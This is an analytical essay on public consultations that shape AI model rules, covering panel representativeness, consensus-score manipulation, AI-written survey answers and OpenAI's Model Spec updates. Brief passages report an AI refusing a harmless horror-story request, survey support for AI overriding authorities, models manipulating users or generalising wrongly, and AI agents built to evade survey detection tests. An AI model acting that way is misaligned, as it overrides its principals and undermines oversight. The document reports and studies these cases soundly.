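Meta summarized the forum around two questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will release agents, and leave out whether they should or how quickly. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for putting such a question to a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

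Meta held another forum with Stanford that month, on AI wearables such as smart glasses. The June report on the forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) describes participants weighing difficult trade-offs about sharing their data. Part of the survey covered who should decide whether people may use AI glasses in different places. A rule about glasses affects everyone the wearer looks at, so the people with the most at stake may not be users.

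The Collective Intelligence Project, which had worked with Anthropic in 2023, also runs recurring international consultations called Global Dialogues. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round on agents developed with the industry forum. In one finding, 28% of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the Dialogues to test assumptions and plan evaluations. The Dialogues help with such work by showing what people think, but they stop well short of giving people a rule to approve.

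Much of what was published in 2026 reported on exercises from 2025. Stanford planned a second industry forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

### Four choices compared

The exercises differ in how they found people, what they asked them to judge and whether participants talked to one another.

| Exercise | Participants | What they judged | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Recruited panel, US | General rules, mostly their own | Voting |
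| Recursive Public, 2023 | Mostly open call, international | Priorities, then one disputed question | Voting, with one meeting in Taiwan |
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Recruited panels, four countries | 38 prepared proposals | Discussion, then a survey |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Recruited panel, 19 countries | Answers to specific prompts | Individual rankings |
| CoVal, 2026 | Mostly the same panel | Criteria for specific answers | Individual ratings |
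| Industry forum on agents, 2025 | Recruited panels, US and India | Uses of agents and safeguards | Discussion, then a survey |

Companies have mostly chosen recruited panels over open calls. This avoids the worst problems of Decide Madrid, where the host had to wait for people to turn up, but someone with a strong view about a chatbot can't take part unless a survey company happens to find them. OpenAI does accept comments from anyone through feedback forms, and it credits forms and public criticism with many changes to the Spec.

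The choice between rules and cases is harder. Rules are easy to agree on and publish, but people may not foresee their consequences, as with the scary story. Cases let people see the consequences, but many rules can explain the same ranking. For example, if two answers discuss a conspiracy theory, one politely and with evidence and the other curtly and without any, someone who prefers the first may value the politeness, the evidence or both. Written reasons help, but only if whoever drafts the rule interprets them correctly.

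Discussion takes far more effort than voting, but Meta's results suggest it can be worthwhile. A company that acted on the first survey's support for constant reminders would have been following an opinion that many people abandoned within a weekend. By then they had heard the other side, though that doesn't prove their later opinion was better.

Collective Constitutional AI came closest to a binding result. The researchers told participants that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot, and they did train one on every principle that made the list. But it was a research model, so keeping the promise required little of Anthropic. The other exercises produced advice. OpenAI said future proposals would be less likely to pass if they changed rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, where the firmest rules are.

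Companies could combine these designs by showing people cases, letting them discuss the disagreements, drafting a rule from what they say, and then asking whether they accept the draft, with examples of what it would change. Cost is a weak reason to skip the last step. OpenAI got 685 of its original participants to come back and rank more answers, and it could have shown them its proposed rules as well.

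## Who is heard, and who could organize, in public input on AI

Recruited panels solve the main problem of an open website because the host decides whom to invite, so enthusiasts can't fill the places just by turning up. But the host usually invites people a survey company can reach, most of whom have signed up to answer questions for money, and some drop out.

### Who is missing from the panels

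About a third of OpenAI's 2025 panel lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, for a representation ratio of about 8. Participants also had to read English, which most people can't. In India, for example, people who can compare four chatbot answers in English tend to be richer and better educated than the rest of the country. Participants could reply in their own language, but this helped only those who could read the answers.

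Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 exercise, covered only the United States and left out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI. Huang and colleagues thought the exclusion wouldn't bias the panel much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two in five had not, and chatbots may still affect their jobs or their children's homework. The researchers also couldn't balance the panel by race, because they could use only the categories the survey company tracked.

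Many panel members take surveys very often. Prolific is a website that pays people to take part in studies. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, 40% of about 800 Prolific users had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. *Public opinion trends in American society* warns that such professional respondents may differ from other people. They may, for instance, be unusually comfortable with computers, which matters in a survey about AI.

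More people drop out when an exercise demands more time. For Meta's 2023 weekend forum, about a third of the people interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited came. At that rate, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in about 13% of the people interviewed. Organizers can't match attendees to the population on willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots as easily as they can on age and sex.

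About 1,000 people contributed to CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of criteria for good answers, and 685 of them returned for a follow-up study. Suppose 60% of those who returned supported a rule. Support in the original panel would be 41% if everyone who stayed away opposed the rule, and 73% if they all supported it. The true figure would probably be much closer to 60%, but we couldn't tell how close from the returning participants' answers alone.

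As a check, OpenAI also recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. Hitzig and colleagues report that the original participants' criteria predicted both groups' choices about equally well, which suggests that the first panel's views weren't peculiar to its members. But the newcomers were survey participants too, so the check can't show what people who never take surveys would have said.

### Which public a global model has

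A city can count its residents, but the public for an AI model could be its users, the citizens of the country where the company is based, or everyone the model affects. Anthropic has tried the first two definitions.

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer, and its *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports their answers in 70 languages. Those 81,000 people had chosen both to use Claude and to discuss it with its maker, so the interviews left out people who had given up on AI or never wanted it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans that included people who don't use AI and weighted the results by age, sex, education and race. Only 15% trusted AI companies to govern their own products.

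Asking only a model's users, rather than the whole population, can reverse a result. Suppose 70% of users want the model to give blunt medical advice, but only 40% of non-users do. If a quarter of the population uses the model, overall support is 47.5%, which is short of a majority.

The mix of countries matters in the same way. If 70% of Americans and 40% of everyone else support a rule, a panel that is one-third American will show 50% support. With Americans at their actual share of the world's population, support would be about 41%. Counting each country equally, so that Iceland has as much weight as India, would give another result.

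Which of these publics is right depends on the question. Users have the best claim to decide how long a chatbot's answers should be, because they read them. Non-users have a strong claim to a say in rules about political persuasion or about helping someone write a complaint against a neighbor. A company could at least publish results separately for users and non-users and for each country, so that readers can see when the outcome depends on who was asked.

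OpenAI suggests that future work might define several defaults instead of one, each reflecting a different set of views. This would suit matters of taste, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement over what a model may do to a third person, who has no say in which default the user picks.

### Whether 1,000 people are enough

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

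Here p is the share who support something and n is the number of people asked. With 1,000 people and support at 50%, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. The margin hardly depends on the size of the population, so 1,000 people can be used to estimate support across the world about as precisely as in Belgium. With Anthropic's 51,993 people, the margin would be 0.4 points.

By that standard, 1,000 people is plenty, because few decisions about a chatbot should depend on whether support is 58% or 61%. But that margin applies only to questions everybody answers, and most participants in these exercises see only a fraction of the material. In CoVal, an average of about 17 participants rated the criteria for each prompt, and the margin for a yes-or-no question put to 17 people is 24 points. Conclusions that pool hundreds of prompts are much firmer than conclusions about any one prompt.

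Collective Constitutional AI also collected few votes per statement. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 statements that passed moderation, each statement would have averaged about 139, divided between two opinion groups. The researchers kept statements with a consensus score of at least about 0.723. Many statements just above and below that cutoff could easily have changed places if a different 1,000 people had voted.

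The formula also assumes that everyone selected takes part. When people refuse or drop out, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the views of those who take part. If supporters of a rule are twice as likely to join as opponents, an evenly split population will appear to support it by 67% to 33%, whether the panel has 1,000 members or a million.

A poll's margin of error doesn't reflect whether people have had time to think. During Meta's weekend forum, support among American participants for constant reminders that a chatbot is a bot fell by 15 points, about five times the margin of error for a sample of 1,000. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each behavior by itself. Someone could approve of a model writing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on the model.

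A random sample may miss small minorities altogether. A group that makes up 0.1% of the world's population has about 8 million members, but a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. A group that makes up 1% would have about ten members in the sample, too few to show much about what the group thinks. Where a rule mainly affects one minority, such as deaf users or a persecuted religious group, a separate panel of its members would be far more informative.

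Minorities who take part can still lose every vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, since a statement needed roughly 85% support in both opinion groups. But suppose a minority makes up 5% of each group, and all of them object to a statement that 90% of the others support. The agreement rate is 85.5% in each group and the score is 0.731, so the statement gets in.

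Even a perfect sample would leave the question of consent, because the other eight billion people didn't choose the panel and can't vote it out. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a related argument in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They say that where power is unequal and disagreement runs deep, using language models to summarize opinions or predict votes shouldn't replace the fair and transparent procedures people need to settle their differences. If accuracy were all that mattered, a company with a good enough model could skip the panel and use the model's predictions of its answers. Countries still hold elections even when opinion polls are accurate, because voting also gives people control over who governs them.

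A company could reasonably consult 1,000 well-chosen people to find out whether a rule is widely disliked, but it would be less justified in citing their answers to tell those who dislike the rule that the public had approved it.

### Who writes the questions

OpenAI chose both the prompts and the possible answers. Hitzig and colleagues explain that the prompts came from scenarios tied to 12 sections of the February 2025 Model Spec. They covered topics such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Judging by the section titles, none was about advertising or how OpenAI uses people's conversations. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer to a prompt but couldn't propose a different subject.

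OpenAI had sensible reasons for this. It wanted to improve an existing document, and asking people about concrete cases is easier than asking them to invent a rulebook. But a panel can be representative and still be asked only the questions its host finds useful. The company is the best-organized group in these exercises, and it doesn't need fake supporters if it can leave out questions on which the public would disagree with it.

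A company will sometimes ask an awkward question, as Anthropic did with its question about trust in AI companies. But that was an opinion survey, and no rule for Claude depended on the answer.

Software can also narrow the choices. Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, ran a project in which a language model questioned people in focus groups, summarized what they said and generated policy ideas for them to vote on. According to Lazar and Manuali, another project used a chatbot to reduce each person's conversation to a few key values. A participant may not notice if the model's summary drops the point they care about most.

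Polis lets participants write statements, but its software controls who sees them. Under the rules Gelauff reconstructed from its code, new statements get a boost, and the software then favors those that attract agreement. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and divide the groups equally sharply, but everyone agreed with one and everyone disagreed with the other. The first gets 121 times the priority of the second, and with 30 votes each it gets 961 times the priority. An idea that its first few readers dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it.

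A software bug turned this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026, apparently without most organizers knowing. Gelauff points out that the bug could serve as a natural experiment if researchers can work out which conversations it affected. Comparing those conversations with earlier ones would show how much of the agreement Polis finds depends on what it shows people.

### Answers written by AI

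Some people on online survey panels may be using AI to write their answers, and some respondents may be AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested samples from seven survey services. They first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best told the two groups apart. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026.

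Some of those who failed were surely human. If real people fail 2.4% of the time online as well, and every AI agent fails, the share of agents is:

share of AI agents = (failure rate − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%)

This gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure could be close to zero, because Prolific participants' failure rate wasn't statistically different from that of the people tested in person. People who paste in text or look things up may also fail more often at home than in front of a researcher.

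Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found a smaller problem. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a machine had probably written, though Mechanical Turk again did worst, at around 16%. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to a panel that accepts anyone. The two studies differ on the size of the problem, but in both it depends heavily on where a host buys its panel.

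False answers can change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, a question worryingly close to the ones AI companies ask. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, the overall average was significantly higher than among the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the suspect responses.

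People who let AI answer surveys for them mostly aren't trying to influence anything. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes them as participants hoping to earn a few dollars without doing the work. Evading detection can also cost more than they would earn. An expert who knew all the detection tests built an agent that evaded them, but each completed survey cost $6.23 to run and paid only $1. A group that wanted to change a rule might accept that cost, since a hundred such answers would come to about $620, but it would still need a hundred accounts that the survey company accepted as real people.

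Real people who get help from AI are a more common problem. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which nearly a third of the Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report a pilot on the same site in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, and some people may have wanted only a translation, but many of the answers read as though a chatbot had written them.

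Rilla and colleagues warn that AI-written answers vary less than human ones and lean toward Western norms, which can hide minority views. OpenAI used participants' written explanations to judge proposed changes to its rules. If a participant asked ChatGPT for those explanations, OpenAI would be learning what its own model predicts people want. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale in the OpenAI study. Multiple-choice answers and live discussion would be less exposed to this problem than written explanations.

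### How a few votes can change a consensus score

Polis's consensus score protects a smaller opinion group from being outvoted, but it also gives each of that group's members more influence.

Suppose 100 people in a large group and 50 in a small one vote on each of three statements, and a statement needs a score of 0.723 to be included. The table shows how many coordinated accounts it would take to change each result, if the software placed all of them in the small group and the groups otherwise stayed the same.

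| Statement | Large group agreeing | Small group agreeing | Score | Coordinated votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the line | 90 of 100 | 39 of 50 | 0.702 | 6 to get it in |
| Just above the line | 90 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 0.756 | 3 to keep it out |
| Opposed by the small group | 90 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 0.360 | 103 to get it in |

For the first statement, six extra agree votes raise the small group's rate from 78% to 80.4%, and 0.90 × 0.804 is just over 0.723. The same six votes would have almost no effect in the large group, where getting the statement in would take 37. Blocking a statement takes even fewer votes than promoting one, because the threshold is so high that a few objections matter. The third statement shows the method's strength, since an organizer would need more than twice as many accounts as the small group has real voters to make the group appear to support something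 it opposes.

Polis also makes organized voting harder because participants can't choose which statement to vote on next. In Anthropic's exercise, people cast an average of about 38 votes each, and there were 275 statements. At that rate, only about one account in seven would reach any given statement, so a campaign would need more than 40 accounts to cast six votes on it, unless each account kept voting until the statement came up. New votes can also change how the software groups participants, which makes a campaign's effect harder to predict.

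Identity checks are weaker. Gelauff notes that Polis normally recognizes participants by a browser cookie, so one person may count as several, though hosts can require a login. Anthropic's exercise may contain an innocent example. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 people, but the two opinion groups they show have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094. The extra 92 could be people who came back on another device, or staff testing the website.

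Researchers have studied manipulation more closely in Community Notes, the system the social network X uses to add corrections to posts. It shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, the same idea as the consensus score but with different mathematics. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated coordinated voting on real data from X. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median quality score, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% over the threshold for display.

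That figure covers only the core calculation, without X's other protections against coordinated raters, and X has since added defenses based on the research. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) studied blocking instead, using simulated raters and notes, and found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing. Neither percentage applies to Polis, which works too differently, but people can clearly fake agreement between opposing groups.

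### Open forms, closed panels and who would bother

OpenAI's public feedback forms don't limit how many people can comment, so an organized group can send a comment from every member and add fake ones. If 2,000 members of a campaign and 1,000 other people comment on a rule, the campaign has two-thirds of the comments. Suppose OpenAI instead picks 1,000 people at random from a survey company's list of 200,000 that includes the same 2,000 members. On average, ten of the members would be picked, or 1% of those chosen, which matches their share of the list.

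Random selection therefore protects better against organized groups than any identity check could, because it works even when every member is genuine. It works less well if the survey company fills places with whoever accepts first, since a group can watch for the survey and tell its members to respond quickly. A closed panel also relies on a single supplier, and if that supplier's list is full of false accounts, the host may have no independent way to find out.

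Forms do less harm if the company judges comments as arguments instead of counting them. One person who spots a contradiction in the Model Spec deserves as much attention as 5,000 who send the same complaint. But staff who read 5,000 complaints will probably conclude that the subject is important. Nobody outside the company can tell whether staff changed a rule because of an argument or because of the number of complaints.

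Many groups have a reason to try to sway public input on AI. A tobacco company would benefit if models discussed nicotine more favorably, and a company that sells AI models might like rules that its competitors find hard to follow. Governments care how chatbots describe their wars, borders and elections, and they can be patient. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* reports researchers' warning that coordinated AI personas could create a false impression of public consensus. Campaigns on abortion or animal welfare have real members who sincerely want models to change. They would be doing nothing wrong by writing in, but their views would still be overrepresented.

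No one has publicly documented an outside group capturing a public-input exercise on AI. The evidence on survey agents comes from other surveys, and the work on Community Notes consists of simulations. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 Polis conversations he collected because of concerns about vote integrity, but he doesn't identify them or say that anyone had captured them.

This is weak reassurance, because few people seem to have looked. Anthropic published anonymized votes from its 2023 exercise and OpenAI released its participants' responses, so outside researchers could search both datasets for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Feedback forms are harder to check from outside.

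Organized groups have also had little to gain so far from capturing these exercises. Most produced advice that the company running them could ignore, and a group that captured OpenAI's panel would still have had to get its proposal past the company's internal reviewers. If companies start promising to adopt what the public chooses, as they should if they want people to take part, capturing the process will become much more valuable. They would need to secure it against capture before making that promise.

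## What is lost between public input and model behavior

Even if a company asks a fair sample of the public how its model should behave, and nobody tampers with the answers, what people asked for can still be lost. Someone has to clean and summarize the responses, decide which ones to act on, and turn those into rules. Engineers then train a model, which may not follow the rules, and the next version of the rules may leave out what the public requested. Most of the evidence on these stages comes from OpenAI, which has published a good deal about its own process.

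### Turning fifteen criteria into four

CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of criteria for good answers, shows roughly how much summarizing removes. The full version averages 15.4 criteria per prompt. The short version, CoVal-core, has four for about 95% of prompts and two or three for the rest, which is about a quarter as many. The loss of content is smaller than the drop in number, because a language model merged criteria that meant the same thing.

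Some of what disappeared was important. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants favored stating a clear moral objection, but also keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, and CoVal-core includes neither. A model can get full marks without saying that the discrimination is wrong, as long as it warns about the legal risks, challenges the stereotype, describes the business advantages of women leaders and doesn't encourage job ads aimed at men.

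Merging can also change what people asked for. One criterion for answers about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal was to point out patriarchal power dynamics and potential drawbacks for women. In CoVal-core, the model only has to mention how polygyny affects gender equality, though the request for simple analogies survived. Hitzig and colleagues explain that the process looks for highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other, which favors points nobody objects to. A harmless preference about style can therefore outlast a serious point that people disagree about.

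The cleaning before this step also involves judgment. Most of OpenAI's examples of rejected entries are clearly useless, such as "+1". Another was "be neutral and take a position on one side", which OpenAI treated as a contradiction. The participant may have wanted both sides of the argument followed by a conclusion, which is a reasonable request despite the poor wording. On universal basic income, a different participant asked more clearly for an answer that covered the positives and negatives to reach its conclusion. That request passed the cleaning, but the merged criterion leaves the conclusion to the user.

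CoVal-core, the summary, put 76% of pairs of answers in the same order as participants' average ranking, compared with 75% for the full version, so summarizing did no harm by this measure. But an average ranking gives little weight to minorities, so it is a poor test of whether the summary dropped their wishes. A better test would check how well CoVal-core predicts the rankings of the people whose criteria it left out.

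OpenAI had already seen a minority lose out in one of the democratic input projects it funded. According to its report on those projects, every session of that project included a few people who felt strongly that restricting an AI's answers to certain questions was always wrong, and majority voting produced rules they strongly disagreed with.

Many of the criteria in the full version conflict, so no answer could meet them all and any summary had to drop some. OpenAI published the full list next to the summary, which at least lets other people check what the summary left out.

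### From rankings to draft rules

CoVal came out in January 2026, after OpenAI had already used the same participants' rankings and explanations to change its Model Spec. OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the group, so a preference held strongly by a minority was unlikely to become a proposal.

In the automated part of the work, OpenAI gave a reasoning model large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and single conversations to find subtler ones. OpenAI reports that the proposals from the two methods overlapped substantially. This is mildly reassuring, but both methods relied on the same model's interpretation of the Spec, so they could easily have shared its mistakes.

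OpenAI then sorted the proposals into two types: clarifications, which reword a rule whose principle already fits what participants wanted, and changes of principle, which alter the policy itself. Changes to the firmest rules were the least likely to pass. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called these platform-level rules in April, and OpenAI had renamed them root-level rules by October.

### Three proposals and what happened to them

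OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by a company that sells AI services, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both summarize the study and describe the same three outcomes. OpenAI probably adopted other changes too, because it credits several improvements to public input in its release notes.

| What participants favored | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
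| Political content for a broad audience, on any topic | Adopted as a clarification | It fit the existing policy |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Set aside | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

The adopted change is modest. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27 keeps that condition and lets the model write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. A model that refuses to write a speech for an unpopular candidate now breaks the rules more clearly, but OpenAI had never meant it to refuse.

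Two other passages in the October version look as though they came from the study. One has the model respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, such as a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. An OpenAI researcher had inferred from the responses that participants would want this. The other lets the model criticize pseudoscientific practices such as conversion therapy. Participants had disagreed with the Spec about criticism of pseudoscience, among other areas. The connection is likely but unproven, and OpenAI had other good reasons to improve how its models handle suicide.

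The October version kept the ban on tailored political persuasion at the root level, so neither users nor developers can switch it off. The ban applies even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he may vote for Candidate X and wants the model to change his mind. The model should give him only general arguments for the other candidate, because otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

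OpenAI has since kept this restriction in its usage policies, which apply to its customers. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits individualized or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one before sending it. The same policies also limit the change that participants did get, so reading only the Model Spec would make that change look larger than it is. A user can ask for help with a speech, but a campaign can't use the model to produce posts on a large scale, even if they are written for everybody.

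OpenAI's public announcement on the erotica proposal went further than its Model Spec, the document that was supposed to describe the model's behavior. In October 2025, the company said that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics by saying that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the policy to the treatment of R-rated films. Less than two weeks later, the new Model Spec still ruled out erotica in most contexts, with a note that OpenAI was exploring how to allow it for adults.

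Altman was right that nobody elected OpenAI, which is also a good reason to ask the public such questions and to explain what happened to the answers.

### Did OpenAI adopt what it already favored?

In all three cases, the outcome matched what OpenAI already wanted. It adopted a clearer version of its own policy and rejected a real change to one of its firmest rules. It put off allowing erotica, which it had been leaning toward since users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec in 2024. OwnYourAI's summary also describes the participants' view on erotica as consistent with OpenAI's earlier intentions.

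This resembles the Spanish councils, which were much more likely to carry out proposals that their own politicians and officials supported. But three proposals are far too few to estimate a rate. The summaries give no percentages for the two proposals OpenAI didn't adopt, only that "many" participants or "a large share" supported them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI overruled a majority. OpenAI published the responses, so a researcher could find out from the rankings for those prompts.

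Participants agreed with OpenAI's reading of its Spec about 80% of the time. In those cases nothing had to change, so the agreement gave the public no influence, whether OpenAI had understood the public well or had left out the most awkward questions.

OpenAI's reviewers also considered changes that the company was already working on. If OpenAI had published a dated list of those changes before the survey, outsiders could now tell which proposals changed its plans and which only matched them, as a researcher did with the education minister's plans in Flanders.

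### Effects that participants couldn't see

OpenAI's reasons for not simply adopting what people preferred deserve serious consideration. Participants ranked possible answers to one user at a time. A persuasive letter to one voter may look harmless, but the company has to consider what happens if a campaign orders a million, each written for a different person. Its reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

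The law is another constraint, because a model has to operate legally in many countries, whatever a panel prefers. City officials also reject unlawful proposals.

One of the Model Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm so that it can keep operating. A company could also use a goal like this to reject a rule that most people want, because a few examples would look terrible in the press. That may be understandable, but the company should say it is protecting its reputation rather than call the refusal a safety decision.

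The argument that participants couldn't see the wider effects is also partly a criticism of the study, because OpenAI chose to have people judge conversations one at a time. At Meta's 2023 forum, many participants changed their minds after discussing the proposals. OpenAI could have told its participants about mass political targeting and asked again. If most of them still wanted tailored content, the company might have been right to refuse anyway, but it would have been overruling an informed opinion.

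OpenAI gave public reasons for the proposals it didn't adopt, whereas Spanish councils gave none for about two-thirds of the proposals they changed or didn't carry out. But OpenAI never checked the final wording with participants, and it concedes that a proper check would require going back to people with both the proposed rule and its effects on the model.

### One principle out of 75

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI avoided the problem of company review by training a research model on all 75 of the public's principles. But Anthropic reported adding only one principle from the research to the constitution of Claude, the model its customers use. That principle, described in the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, encourages respect for disability rights.

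Only one of the 75 principles in the public constitution, or 1.3%, is known to have made it into a released model. That percentage is a little unfair to Anthropic, because about half of the public's ideas were already in its own constitution. Still, dozens of the others were new.

The successful principle was also among the easiest to accept. Few people oppose respect for disabled people, and the research model trained on the public's constitution had shown a comparatively large drop in disability bias. In a Spanish council, it would probably have counted as a low-cost proposal that didn't challenge existing policy.

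It may have survived the rewriting of Claude's constitution in January 2026, depending on how generously one reads the new text. Anthropic now asks Claude to weigh, among many other considerations, fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups, which would include disabled people. But Anthropic could easily have written that without consulting the public, and it hasn't published anything linking a passage in the new constitution to the 2023 panel.

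Some of the public's other principles clearly fared worse. Participants had asked for the response that was "least scary", which led the research model to refuse a request for a horror story. The 2026 constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction as an example of being too cautious. Anthropic was probably right about this, and many of the participants might agree if they saw the refusal, but nobody has asked them.

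### From the text to the model

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to about three months ahead of what its models do, so a delay is normal. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully match the document:

- Training may not have caught up with the latest text.
- Training can accidentally teach the model something that contradicts the text.
- No training can cover every situation that users will bring up.
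- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

The last is the most troubling for public input. If participants ask a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the training examples all mention a lost job, the model may learn to react to unemployment instead. It would then pass a test built from similar examples but miss a teenager who says everyone would be better off without her.

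Each user sees only a tiny share of a model's conversations, and some failures are hard to recognize even in one's own. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan gives the example of a user who doesn't notice that a model is manipulating them. He also warns that developers might respond to public input by changing the model spec without changing the model.

A model's behavior can also change without any change to its specification. Developers give their models a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Chan, an unauthorized change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led the model to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. A similar change could make a model stop following a rule that the public had requested, even if the rule remained in the published specification.

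### How closely models follow the Spec

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests of whether models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the text-only parts of the Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance. A response passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

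GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, o3 80% and GPT-5 Instant 82%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, though OpenAI trained its older models before it wrote some of the rules. The small gap at the top between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking could easily be chance, because with 596 tests the margin of error around a score of 87% is about 2.7 percentage points. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses when it came first. Researchers checked the grading notes against human judgments of sample responses, but that doesn't rule out a bias toward the model's own style.

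Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. An 87% score therefore doesn't mean that a model breaks the rules in 13% of real conversations. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests, and people who try to trick a model or talk to it for hours would probably find more failures.

For anyone following a single public proposal, the bigger problem is that each point has only two or three tests. If a model followed a rule in just 70% of the relevant conversations, its chance of passing three independent tests would be:

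0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

So about a third of the time, a rule that the model often ignores would appear to have a perfect record. The number of tests needed to measure compliance with one rule to within five percentage points is roughly:

tests needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.05²

Here p is the true compliance rate. When p is 87%, the formula gives about 174 tests. Writing that many tests for each of the 225 points would be a big job, but writing them for a handful of rules from the public would not.

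These tests also measure how closely a model follows OpenAI's document, so a model can do well on them and still miss much of what participants wanted. In one CoVal prompt, a user asked for help adopting a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. GPT-5-Chat refused, as OpenAI would want. But it didn't clearly explain the legal penalties or suggest an expert in Guatemalan adoption law, both of which participants had asked for.

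### New versions and new models

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. In December 2025, after the October version, it added principles for users under 18, which it describes as informed by expert guidance (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In August 2026, according to its release notes, it clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance written for older models.

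Each revision of OpenAI's Model Spec could weaken or remove a sentence that came from the public. Outsiders can check for this more easily than they can at most city halls, because OpenAI keeps the source text in a public repository. But unless OpenAI labels the sentences that came from participants, outsiders can't identify them from the repository, and an editor revising the text two years later may not know which they are either.

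Models are also replaced quickly. One of the four answers that participants ranked for each prompt in 2025 came from GPT-4o. OpenAI announced in its release notes that it would retire that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after publishing the study. Residents can expect to keep a new city playground for years, but a company has to teach the public's rule to every new model, and each model may fail to learn it. A tracker that marked a proposal "implemented" would soon be out of date unless the proposal was tested again.

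### The Democracy Levels framework

*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya et al., 2024) proposes a scale for how much power the public has. It runs from level 0, where an organization makes all the decisions on a subject by itself, to level 5, where democratic processes have full control, including over how those processes work. In between, the public advises at the lower levels, while at the higher levels its decisions become binding and it gains more control over which questions to decide.

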